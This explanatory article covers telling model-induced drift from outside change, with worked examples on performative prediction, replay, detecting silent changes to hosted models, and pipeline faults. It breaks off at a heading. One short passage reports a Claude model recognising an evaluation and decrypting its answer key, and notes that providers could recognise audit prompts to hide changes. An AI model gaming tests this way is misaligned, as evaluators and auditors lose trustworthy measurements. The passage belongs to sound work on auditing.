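# Telling drift caused by an AI system from drift in the world around it

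## What drift is and how a model can cause it

In machine learning, drift is a lasting change in the data a deployed model receives, in its outputs, or in their accuracy. A model learns from past records, and its makers usually assume that future cases will resemble them. The resemblance fades as populations age, prices rise and laws change. A model can also cause some of the drift that its monitors later detect, because people act on its predictions and their actions change the data it later receives. Most work on drift, however, treats it as something that happens to a model from outside.

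A hospital might use a model to estimate, at discharge, how likely each patient is to return within a month. Nurses phone the patients with high scores and arrange extra care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of the field, uses this kind of model as a running example, but the numbers here are invented. Before the calls began, 30% of high-scoring patients came back. A year later 22% do, so the model overstates the risk, and the monitoring software raises an alarm.

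A new clinic may have opened nearby, so the same patients now do better. That would be environmental drift, which would have happened whatever the model did. Or the phone calls may be working. That would be model-induced drift, because the system's earlier outputs have changed the people it makes predictions about. Or a software update may have changed how the model counts earlier admissions, so it now gives high scores to healthier people. That would be a behaviour change, which means the system responds differently to the same inputs. Any of the three could produce the same alarm and the same 22%.

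### The reference and the drift

The reference is the recorded data, behaviour or performance against which someone later compares a deployed system. It can stay fixed or move. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce, compares each new stretch of data with a static set from before the drift on one dataset, and compares each window with the one just before it on another. The choice matters most for slow change. A moving reference follows the data, so a rate that falls by a tenth of a point each week may never set off an alarm, even though it falls about five points in a year. A reference recorded after launch already includes whatever effect the model had on its users by then, so comparing later data with it hides that effect.

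Let X be the model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. At time t, they follow a joint distribution P_t(X, Y), which gives the frequency of each combination of input and outcome. Drift has occurred between times s and t if P_s(X, Y) ≠ P_t(X, Y). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes several shapes of drift. Abrupt drift happens at once. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while as more and more cases follow the new one. In incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) adds recurring drift, such as the difference between weekday and weekend use of public transport. The shape of drift is weak evidence of its cause. If the nurses all start phoning on the same Monday, the drop may be as abrupt as one that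 follows a new law.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone, which is how common each kind of input is. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), which is how likely each outcome is for a given kind of input.

Covariate shift and concept shift can both come from changes in the world outside the model. As a population ages, a hospital sees more patients in their eighties. This is covariate shift if an 80-year-old with given symptoms is as ill as before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of concept shift in which patients become resistant to a drug, so the same dose no longer has the same effect.

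A model can also cause either kind of drift. Fybish and Susnjak describe a triage system that causes covariate shift because it changes the pattern of patients' arrivals but not the link between symptoms and illnesses. They class the readmission model under concept shift because a successful intervention changes the link between a patient's record and a return to hospital.

A monitor can detect covariate shift as the inputs arrive. It can detect concept shift only once the outcomes are known, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out for risk decisions. Outcomes take a month to arrive for readmissions and can take years for loans.

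A change in P(Y | X) may reflect a change in anything that X leaves out, not necessarily in how the world works. Nothing about hearts or lungs changed when the nurses started phoning. The model's inputs don't include the phone call, so its benefit appears as a weaker link between the record and the return. Barboza and colleagues describe a similar case in which the change comes from the world instead of the model. In their example, sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment, but nobody records how sick they are. If severe illness becomes more common, the observed association between treatment and recovery may change even though the treatment works as well as before.

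### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs alter its later inputs or training data. In a self-fulfilling loop, a prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. In a self-defeating loop, people respond to the prediction in a way that prevents the predicted outcome, as with the readmission model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts. When a road is forecast to have light traffic, drivers switch to it and fill it.

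Gower-Winter and colleagues call a loop self-fulfilling if a prediction makes similar cases more common later, and self-defeating if it makes them rarer. The prediction need not be correct. An applicant whom a bank wrongly marks as risky still pays the higher interest rate.

Loops also differ in where they enter the data, and *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts them on this basis. A decision may change who turns up in the data, a person's own characteristics, the recorded value of a feature, or the outcome. It may also change which cases enter the training data. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores never learns whether the others would have repaid, so its training data can drift even if no applicant changes.

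Feedback loops vary greatly in speed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the route that a navigation system ranks as fastest and jam it within minutes. It also describes US school districts that predict which high-school students will graduate and give extra help to those with low scores. The effect of that help may take years to reach the data. Slow loops are probably harder for a monitor to distinguish from drift in the world, because a recommender that narrows its users' interests over many months produces a curve much like that of a change in fashion.

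Whether drift counts as model-induced can depend on what one counts as part of the system. Google Flu Trends estimated doctor visits for flu-like illness from Google searches, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the official US figures. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) doubted that media panic about flu fully explained the errors, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks since August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine had contributed. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments closely tracked the model's errors.

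This evidence is correlational, and Google never published the model's search terms, so the explanation is likely but not proven. If it is right, the drift was environmental for someone who monitored only the flu model, because that model's outputs did not cause the change in people's searches. For someone who monitored Google's search service as a whole, the same drift was model-induced.

### Performative prediction and the distribution map

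*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, provides the standard mathematics of model-induced drift. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Their leading example is a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that he was too pessimistic. If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

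Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on which model is in use. They define a function, the distribution map D(θ), that takes a model's parameters θ (the numbers set during training) and gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that appears once that model is in use.

In the paper's toy example, each case has a feature X, which is +1 or −1. The model gives the outcome a probability of ½ + θX, and the outcome's actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. μ is the link between X and the outcome without any influence from the model, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome.

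If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the outcome happens in 70% of cases with X = +1 while an uninformative model (θ = 0) is in use. An analyst who fits a model to those data gets θ = 0.2, which predicts the 70% rate. Once this new model is in use, the rate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.75. The model's prediction is now five percentage points too low, solely because the model was put into use.

The map rests on two assumptions that a monitor cannot adopt unchanged. The first is that the environment, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The second is that the map stays fixed over time, so the same model produces the same data whenever anyone deploys it. Taken literally, the second assumption rules out environmental drift. It lets researchers prove theorems about retraining, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defend the simplicity as a virtue,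 but a hospital with an unexplained 22% needs a framework in which the outside world can change too.

### Both kinds of drift at once

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, supply one. In their model the data at time t follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

- D_t(θ) is the distribution of the data at time t when the model with parameters θ is in use.
- D(θ) is the distribution map, the part of the data that responds to the model.
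- P_t is a distribution that may change over time for outside reasons and that the model does not affect.
- α_t is a number between 0 and 1, the weight of the outside part at time t.

When α_t = 0, the formula reduces to the setting of Perdomo and colleagues, and when α_t = 1, only outside change remains. In Lee and Zrnic's credit-scoring experiment, D(θ) describes people who adjust whatever features they can to get a better score, and P_t describes people who don't.

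Suppose 60% of the hospital's high-scoring patients live in the area where the nurses arrange care and 40% live outside it, so α = 0.4 in the formula. Before the calls, both groups return at a rate of 30%. Afterwards, the rate inside the area falls to 20%, and the new clinic brings the rate outside it down to 25%. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 25% = 22%. The model caused six percentage points of the eight-point drop, and the clinic caused two.

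If instead the calls have no effect, so the first group's rate stays at 30%, and the clinic cuts the second group's rate to 10%, the overall rate is again 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. The hospital can't tell from the overall rate which of these two histories happened. It could look at the two groups separately, but in many systems nobody knows which people respond to the model. The overall rate can also change because the weight α changes. If the nurses' area shrinks and α rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the overall rate in the first history rises from 22% to 23%, although neither group's rate has changed.

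The formula simplifies a good deal. It lets outside events affect only P_t, whereas a pandemic would affect patients on both sides of the boundary and might also change how much a phone call helps. Lee and Zrnic suggest going beyond linear mixtures in later work. The formula also assumes that the monitor knows which θ is running, so it doesn't cover unrecorded software updates.

### Other names for the same things

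Environmental drift is also called external, exogenous or intrinsic drift. Model-induced drift is also called internal, endogenous or performative drift, and *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) uses "self-induced concept drift". Many authors write "virtual drift" for covariate shift, "real drift" for concept shift, and "self-negating" for self-defeating. "Concept drift" usually means any change in P(X, Y), so it covers covariate shift as well as concept shift. Barboza and colleagues use "endogenous" differently, for a change in how one variable inside a causal system affects another, whether or not a model was involved.

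### Why the cause matters

Gower-Winter and colleagues note that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish drift caused by a model from drift caused by something else. The distinction matters because different causes can require different repairs.

If the new clinic explains the hospital's 22% rate, the hospital should retrain the model on recent records, because the patients really are at lower risk. If the phone calls explain it, the old model only looked wrong because the calls worked, and retraining could do harm. The new model would learn that patients like those the nurses phoned seldom return and give them low scores, so the nurses would stop phoning them and the rate would climb back towards 30%. If the software update explains it, the hospital should undo the update, because retraining would leave the fault in place and fit a new model to it.

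Knowing the type of shift is not enough to choose the right response. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that chooses its response according to whether it faces covariate shift, concept shift or drift in a subgroup. This is useful, but the clinic and the phone calls both produce concept shift and need opposite responses. Even when the cause is wholly external, Lee and Zrnic find that retraining copes with mild change but fails when the change is unpredictable.

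Even a company that changes its own AI system can find it hard to tell that the system's behaviour has changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, addresses complaints that its coding assistant had become worse. Anthropic traced them to three changes of its own: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly. These affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. It later fixed the bug and reversed the other two changes.

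## Splitting the change and testing the model on fixed inputs

Several causes often act at once, as at the hospital where both the phone calls and a new clinic lowered readmissions. The monitor then has to work out how much of the change each cause accounts for. Before calculating anything, the monitor should list every path through which the system's outputs can return to it as inputs, and how long each path takes.

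### Paths from outputs back to inputs

Consider a news app with a recommender that chooses articles for each reader. Its operators replaced the model a year ago, and since then the share of sensational articles among its recommendations has risen from 20% to 32%. (The app is fictional, and so are its figures.) The recommendations can come back to the model in at least five ways:

| Path | What it changes | Delay |
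|---|---|---|
| A reader's clicks enter their reading history | The model's inputs for that reader | Seconds |
| The clicks enter the training data | The model itself | Until the next retraining |
| Readers acquire a taste for what the app shows them | What they click on and search for | Weeks or months |
| Readers who dislike the recommendations leave | The mix of readers | Weeks or months |
| Publishers write more of what the app promotes | The stock of articles | Months |

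The delays can rule out explanations. If the share jumped in the week of the launch, the publishers can't be the reason. If it is still climbing ten months later, reading histories alone are unlikely to explain it. The paths also differ in whom they reach. A change in one reader's taste mostly affects that reader, whereas the publishers' new articles go to everyone, including any readers the operators keep on the old model for comparison. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues' classification of where loops enter the data is a good checklist for paths that the operators have forgotten.

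### The three-part split

Let M(θ; D) be the value of a metric when the model θ runs on the data D. The metric could be an error rate, but here it is the share of sensational recommendations. The old model is θ0 and the new one is θ1. As before, D_t(θ) is the data that appear at time t while θ is in use, so D0(θ0) is last year's data and D1(θ1) is this year's.

This notation keeps the model under test apart from the model that shaped the data. Lee and Zrnic do the same for a model's expected error, in a quantity they call the decoupled performative risk. With the two kept apart, the total change

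M(θ1; D1(θ1)) − M(θ0; D0(θ0))

is the sum of three parts:

- Behaviour change: M(θ1; D1(θ1)) − M(θ0; D1(θ1)). The inputs stay the same and the model differs.
- Influence: M(θ0; D1(θ1)) − M(θ0; D1(θ0)). The old model runs on two sets of this year's inputs, one from readers who had the new model and one from readers who kept the old one.
- World: M(θ0; D1(θ0)) − M(θ0; D0(θ0)). The old model stays in use and time passes.

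The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact for any metric.

At the news app, sensational articles made up 20% of the old model's recommendations a year ago and make up 32% of the new model's now. On the new model's current inputs, the old model would recommend 29%. On the inputs of readers who kept the old model all year, it recommends 23%. Of the 12-point rise, 3 points come from behaviour change (32 − 29), 6 from influence (29 − 23) and 3 from the world (23 − 20). Half of the rise therefore comes from the new model changing readers' histories, so that even the old model would now recommend them more sensational articles.

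### Why the order matters

The calculation above measures the behaviour change on the inputs of readers who had the new model. It could equally use the inputs of the readers who kept the old one. Suppose the new model gives 24% on those, and 21% on last year's inputs. Then the full set of figures is:

| Inputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's, D0(θ0) | 20% | 21% |
| This year's, from readers who kept the old model, D1(θ0) | 23% | 24% |
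| This year's, from readers with the new model, D1(θ1) | 29% | 32% |

If we measure the behaviour change on the middle row, it is 24 − 23 = 1 point. Influence, now measured with the new model, is 32 − 24 = 8 points, and the world's part is still 3. The same 12 points therefore split into 1, 8 and 3 instead of 3, 6 and 3.

Both answers are correct. The two disputed points arise only when both the model and the readers have changed, because the new model responds more strongly than the old one to a history full of sensational articles. Averaging the two orders gives 2, 7 and 3, but I think the average hides what the operators most need to know. Restoring the old model tonight would immediately lower the share by 3 points, from 32% to 29%, while the new model would have added 1 point if nobody's habits had changed. Reporting both figures, or listing the two disputed points separately, is better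 than reporting the average.

### The row that the logs lack

The middle row of the table is the difficult one because D1(θ0) is counterfactual once the operators give everyone the new model. They can observe it only through a holdout, a group kept on the old model. Even then they observe it only in part, because the publishers' response to the new model also affects the holdout and so is counted as change in the world.

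Without a holdout, the operators can fill in the top and bottom rows. They learn that the behaviour change accounts for 1 to 3 points and changed inputs for the other 9 to 11. They can't divide those 9 to 11 points between the system's influence and changes in the world without further assumptions.

The "world" term can also include the old model's influence. Readers in the holdout used the old model for another year, and if it was already drawing them towards sensational articles, its continuing effect is part of the 3 points. The influence term measures only how much more the new model changed people than the old one would have. If both models changed their readers equally, the influence term would be zero, however large the effect of each.

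This difficulty doesn't arise in Lee and Zrnic's formula, because the data depend on the model now in use and not on how long people have had it. With a constant weight α, the difference between D1(θ0) and D0(θ0) is therefore α(P1 − P0), the change in the outside part. This assumption fits drivers choosing a route better than it fits readers who form habits.

A group with no recommender would help. Suppose the operators switched some randomly chosen readers to a plain list of the latest articles a year ago, and the old model now gives 21% on those readers' inputs. Then about 1 of the 3 points came from outside and the other 2 came from another year of the old model. The 1 point is uncertain, because these readers may have lost habits they had picked up from the old model before the year began.

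### Replay

Behaviour change is the easiest of the three parts to measure, because it needs no holdout. It can be measured by replay, which runs a stored model version on stored inputs. Crossed replay runs the old and new models on both the old and new inputs, which fills the top and bottom rows of the table.

To test the model on fixed inputs, the operators have to save a working copy of each version, the settings it ran with, and the exact inputs it received. If the model used a reader's history in March, for example, they need a copy of that history as it was in March.

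Replay works best when the metric depends only on the outputs, like the share of recommended articles that are sensational. It can't show whether a reader would have clicked on an article that only the old model would have offered. Conversations have a similar problem, since a user's second message responds to the first answer. The tester can have the old model generate each answer separately, given the recorded conversation up to that point, but can't know how the user would have replied.

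Many systems also give different outputs to the same input. A language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The probabilities can also fluctuate. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and got slightly different probabilities each time. They attribute such variation to differences between machines and to other users' requests, which the hardware processes in the same batch.

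So one differing answer proves little, and the tester has to compare distributions of answers. If the 32% and the 29% each came from 1,000 independent recommendations, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and a 3-point behaviour change could easily be chance. With 10,000 each, the standard error would be about 0.65 points. An easy safeguard is to run the old model twice on the same inputs first, which shows how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

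### Hosted models that change without notice

Many companies depend on a model that someone else runs. They send requests to an endpoint, which is an address where the provider offers a named model, and the provider may change the model behind that name. After that, the customer can no longer run the old model.

The customer can still save a fixed set of prompts with the old version's answers and send the prompts again later. This fills only the top row of the table. The news app would measure a 1-point behaviour change on last year's inputs but miss the 3-point change on today's. Adding recent prompts every month, while the old version is still answering, would narrow that gap.

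Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the endpoint, and asks whether both could come from one distribution. The test uses an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions:

MMD = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

Here z and z′ are two reference answers to a prompt, w and w′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got good results from a simple k that counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

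Suppose two reference answers agree at 40% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 44%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 35%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.14. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the distance each time. If hardly any shuffles give 0.14 or more, the endpoint is probably serving something else.

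In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published.

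A difference does not necessarily mean a decline, though. On a coding task, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy, with an R² of 0.39.

Later methods are much cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues ask for one token in reply to "x" and compare the average log probabilities of the candidate tokens, using the same kind of shuffle. On a benchmark of small changes to five open models, this method separated changed from unchanged models better than model equality testing did (0.915 against 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146. The method needs an endpoint that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

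In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always gives its top token, so a small change to the model usually doesn't alter its answer to an ordinary prompt, but it can make the model settle on one of the two tokens for a border input. To find border inputs, they send random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the output text.

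Border inputs are specific to one version of one model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts for all models, which seems better suited to a long record.

These tests can show when a change happened but not why. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Their method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the endpoint turned tokens into text. The method can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is far too small to matter to most users. It makes sense to use a cheap test to find when a change happened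 and replay to measure how large it was.

### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

A system's behaviour can change even if nobody changes the model. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's technical account, traced the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that serves the models.

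From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip began to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A software update the same day exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token.

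Replaying the stored weights on a clean test server would have shown no change in behaviour. Anthropic's evaluations also did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load balancing.

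Probes can easily miss a fault of this kind. If 0.8% of requests go to the bad servers, 100 independent requests have a 45% chance of all avoiding them. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a tester who sent all 100 in one conversation would have missed the fault about 99% of the time. The fault was also harder to catch on Amazon's platform, where the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

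Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Some engineers wanted more basic checks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automated checks on small pieces of code.

### Prompts, retrieval, memory and filters

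For a modern assistant, θ has to include the system prompt (the instructions the operator puts before every conversation), the search that retrieves documents, the memory of past conversations, and the filters on inputs and outputs, as well as the trained weights. A change to any of them can change the answer to the same question.

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 did not affect the programming interface to the underlying models, so a customer who sent test prompts there would not have detected them. One of the changes introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, but only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a replay that used only fresh sessions would also have missed it.

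The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found its effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Investigators can test the other components the same way, by restoring the old version of one, leaving the rest as they are, and replaying the inputs. Two components can interact, so the order in which they are restored matters here as well.

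The monitor also has to decide which components count as inputs. If a search returns different documents because the news has changed, the inputs have changed, but if someone altered the ranking rule, the system's behaviour has changed. Memory is harder to classify because the assistant helped write it. I would treat its contents as an input and freeze them for the replay, so that their effect counts as influence, and treat the rules for what to remember as part of the system.

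Logs should also record which model did the work. According to InfoQ (2026), some users complained that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in its most detailed logs.

### Faults in the data pipeline

Replay does not detect errors in the inputs themselves. Suppose a database error at the news app empties many reading histories, and the recommender falls back on popular articles, which tend to be sensational. Both models receive the same empty histories, so replay attributes little of the change to behaviour. If the error affects only the software that feeds the new model, the holdout is unaffected, and the whole effect is counted as influence. The operators would then wrongly conclude that they had changed their readers' tastes.

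*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the pipeline, the software that turns raw records into model inputs. In one case, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls by the same amount whether people listen less or the pipeline fails to match users with their listening records, but more subscribers leave only in the first case.

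They show that a monitor can misjudge a model's performance when it assumes the wrong cause of drift. A standard way to estimate current performance without new outcomes is to reweight old records so that their features match today's. The resulting estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was off by only 0.01 when people really did listen less, but by 0.16 when the records had gone missing, which was worse than assuming no change.

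The remedy is to log what the pipeline does as well as what it produces. Leest and colleagues consider six common faults:

| Fault | What to record |
|---|---|
| One field goes missing | Whether the value was missing before the pipeline filled it in |
| Two tables fail to match | Whether each record found its match |
| A periodic summary is out of date | The age of the summary |
| A live stream of events falls behind | The delay at the moment of prediction |
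| A conversion rule changes | The raw value next to the converted one |
| A whole set of calculations changes | The version that produced each record |

With these records, the tester can reproduce a fault on old data whose outcomes are known. If 60% of ages are missing today, the tester deletes ages from the old records until 60% are missing there too. The tester then reweights the old records to match today's population on the features the fault didn't affect, and runs the model. Running it again without the fault lets the tester estimate how much a repair would help.

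In the experiments, reproducing both kinds of change generally gave the best estimates. For the music service with missing data, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. The size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In one week, a failed match affected many records but repairing it would have helped little, while a changed conversion rule for payments mattered much more.

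Leest and colleagues simulated the faults, and in the main experiments they assumed the monitor had already identified them. Their method also doesn't divide the population's part of the change into the system's influence and changes in the world. It assumes that people who look alike on the unaffected features behave as they did before, and the hospital's phone calls would break that assumption. In the twelve-week trial on the music service, the method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for a reason nobody established. So the method is best used to remove pipeline faults before anyone calculates the three parts.

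A simpler precaution is to store the raw records and rebuild the inputs with both the old and the new pipeline. The pipeline then counts as part of the system, so a fault in it appears as behaviour change.

### Recognisable tests and retrained models

Replay and probes assume that the system treats a test like ordinary use. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries designed to avoid recognisable patterns, although its test requires a genuine copy of the model for comparison. The model may also recognise a test on its own. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises two runs in which Claude suspected it was being evaluated, identified the evaluation and decrypted the answer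 key.

Recorded requests from real users are harder to recognise as tests than invented prompts, but old dates or missing tools can give them away. A pass is also weak evidence because the test covers only the prompts it uses. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes this limit of model equality testing, which it applied to unofficial resellers of well-known models.

The split is less clear when a system keeps learning. If the news app retrains every night on its readers' clicks, the current model has learned from data that earlier versions helped to create. Replay would still correctly show 3 points of behaviour change, since the new model gives different outputs for the same inputs. But some of those points may come from the influence of earlier versions, which reached the new model through its training data instead of through the inputs.

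To estimate how many of the 3 points came from the recommender's effect on the training data, the operators could use the same method to train a second model on data from readers who had no recommender. If this model gave 30% on the inputs where the present model gives 32% and the old one 29%, that effect would account for about 2 of the 3 points, and retraining on recent clicks would probably add more. The comparison requires enough readers without a recommender to train a model on, and few companies are likely to keep such a group.

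## Checking whether the logs can name the cause

Without a holdout, the operators of the news app could not divide 9 to 11 points of their 12-point rise between the recommender's influence and changes in the world. Better analysis of the same logs would not have helped, because a world in which a system influences people and a world in which it doesn't can produce exactly the same records.

### Two explanations for the same sales

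Suppose a chain of shops uses a model to forecast weekly sales of a bottled drink. For a shop with x regular customers, the model forecasts ŷ = 2x bottles, and the staff put that many on a display by the door. According to the logs, every shop sells y = 5x bottles, far more than forecast.

Perhaps a shop with x regular customers would sell 5x bottles wherever the drink stood, so sales are y = 5x and the forecast ŷ has no influence. Or perhaps the shop would sell only 3x bottles without a display, and each bottle on display brings one extra sale, so y = 3x + ŷ. Since ŷ is always 2x, that also comes to 5x. A shop with 100 regular customers gets a forecast of 200 and sells 500 either way.

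Now the chain switches to a more cautious model, ŷ = x. The shop still sells 500 bottles if displays don't affect sales, but 300 + 100 = 400 if they do.

Explanations in between also work. If ε is, as before, how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, then y = (5 − 2ε)x + εŷ fits the logs perfectly for any value of ε.

### The general result

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that the shops' problem is a general one. They want to know

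g(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for cases with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. The "do" marks that intervention. The function g is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

Their Proposition 3 concerns a deterministic model f, which always gives the same prediction for the same features. If the outcome depends on the prediction, and more than one value is possible, g is not identifiable from data collected while f was in use.

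The proof constructs an alternative to g, h(x, ŷ) = g(x, f(x)), which replaces ŷ with the deployed model's prediction. In every logged case ŷ equals f(x), so h and g agree. Because the outcome depends on the prediction, they differ for some predictions that f never made. In the shop example, if the true function is g = 3x + ŷ, then h = 3x + 2x = 5x, which is the explanation without influence. The same construction works for any deterministic model that influences outcomes.

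The proposition assumes that the model doesn't change who appears in the data or what their features are, that each prediction affects only the person it is about, and that nothing outside the system drifts. A monitor can seldom assume all this, but dropping the assumptions doesn't help identify the cause from the logs, because it adds possible explanations without ruling out any that already fit.

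### Overlap

The shops' logs lack overlap, the condition that similar cases received different predictions or treatments. Every shop with 100 regular customers got a forecast of 200, so none of them can be compared with a similar shop that got a forecast of 100. Shops with 50 regular customers did get forecasts of 100, but they are not similar enough for the comparison.

*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) states the overlap condition formally. For an action U and background information Z, it requires p(u | z) > 0 for every possible action u and every z that occurs. A deterministic system never satisfies this, because z fixes the action. Even a system with some randomness may fail it in practice. For example, a recommender's choice can depend on a user's full history, and few users share the same long history.

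How much overlap a monitor needs depends on the question. To predict what will happen under a particular new model, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require only that the old model had some chance of giving each case the prediction the new one would give. Logs from a slightly random system may therefore be enough to judge a small update but not a large one.

A monitor can check for overlap before attempting causal analysis. There is no overlap if the logged inputs are enough to reproduce every prediction exactly. If near-identical inputs received different predictions, the monitor still has to find out why. Suppose the forecasting model also used a shop's distance from a football stadium, which nobody logged. Shops of the same size would then have different forecasts, but the stadium would also affect their sales directly. Variation that can affect the outcome only through the prediction, such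 as random noise in the predictions, is much more useful.

### The cost of ignoring influence

An analyst at the chain might ignore the displays and fit y = 5x to the logs. Proposition 1 of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gives the error this causes when the chain changes its model. It assumes that the outcome is some function of the features plus εŷ, that both models are deterministic, and that the analyst's method can fit the old data perfectly. The distance between the models is

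d² = E[(f_old(x) − f_new(x))²]

and the increase in the analyst's expected loss lies between two bounds:

(m/2) ε² d² ≤ increase ≤ (L/2) ε² d²

The constants m and L describe how sharply the loss function curves. For squared error both are 2, so the increase is exactly ε²d². At a shop with 100 regular customers, the two forecasts differ by 100 bottles. If ε = 1, the squared error grows by 10,000, which is the square of the 100 bottles by which 5x overstates sales. If the new forecast were 1.8x instead of x, the analyst would be wrong by only 20 bottles.

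A monitor can calculate d before a release by replaying both models on stored inputs. It can't get ε from the logs, but it can calculate the error for several plausible values and check whether any error is large enough to matter. The formula also implies that a release that hardly changes the predictions will cause little error, even if the system strongly influences people. A smooth release of a similar model is therefore not evidence that the system has no effect on people.

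### Feedback over time

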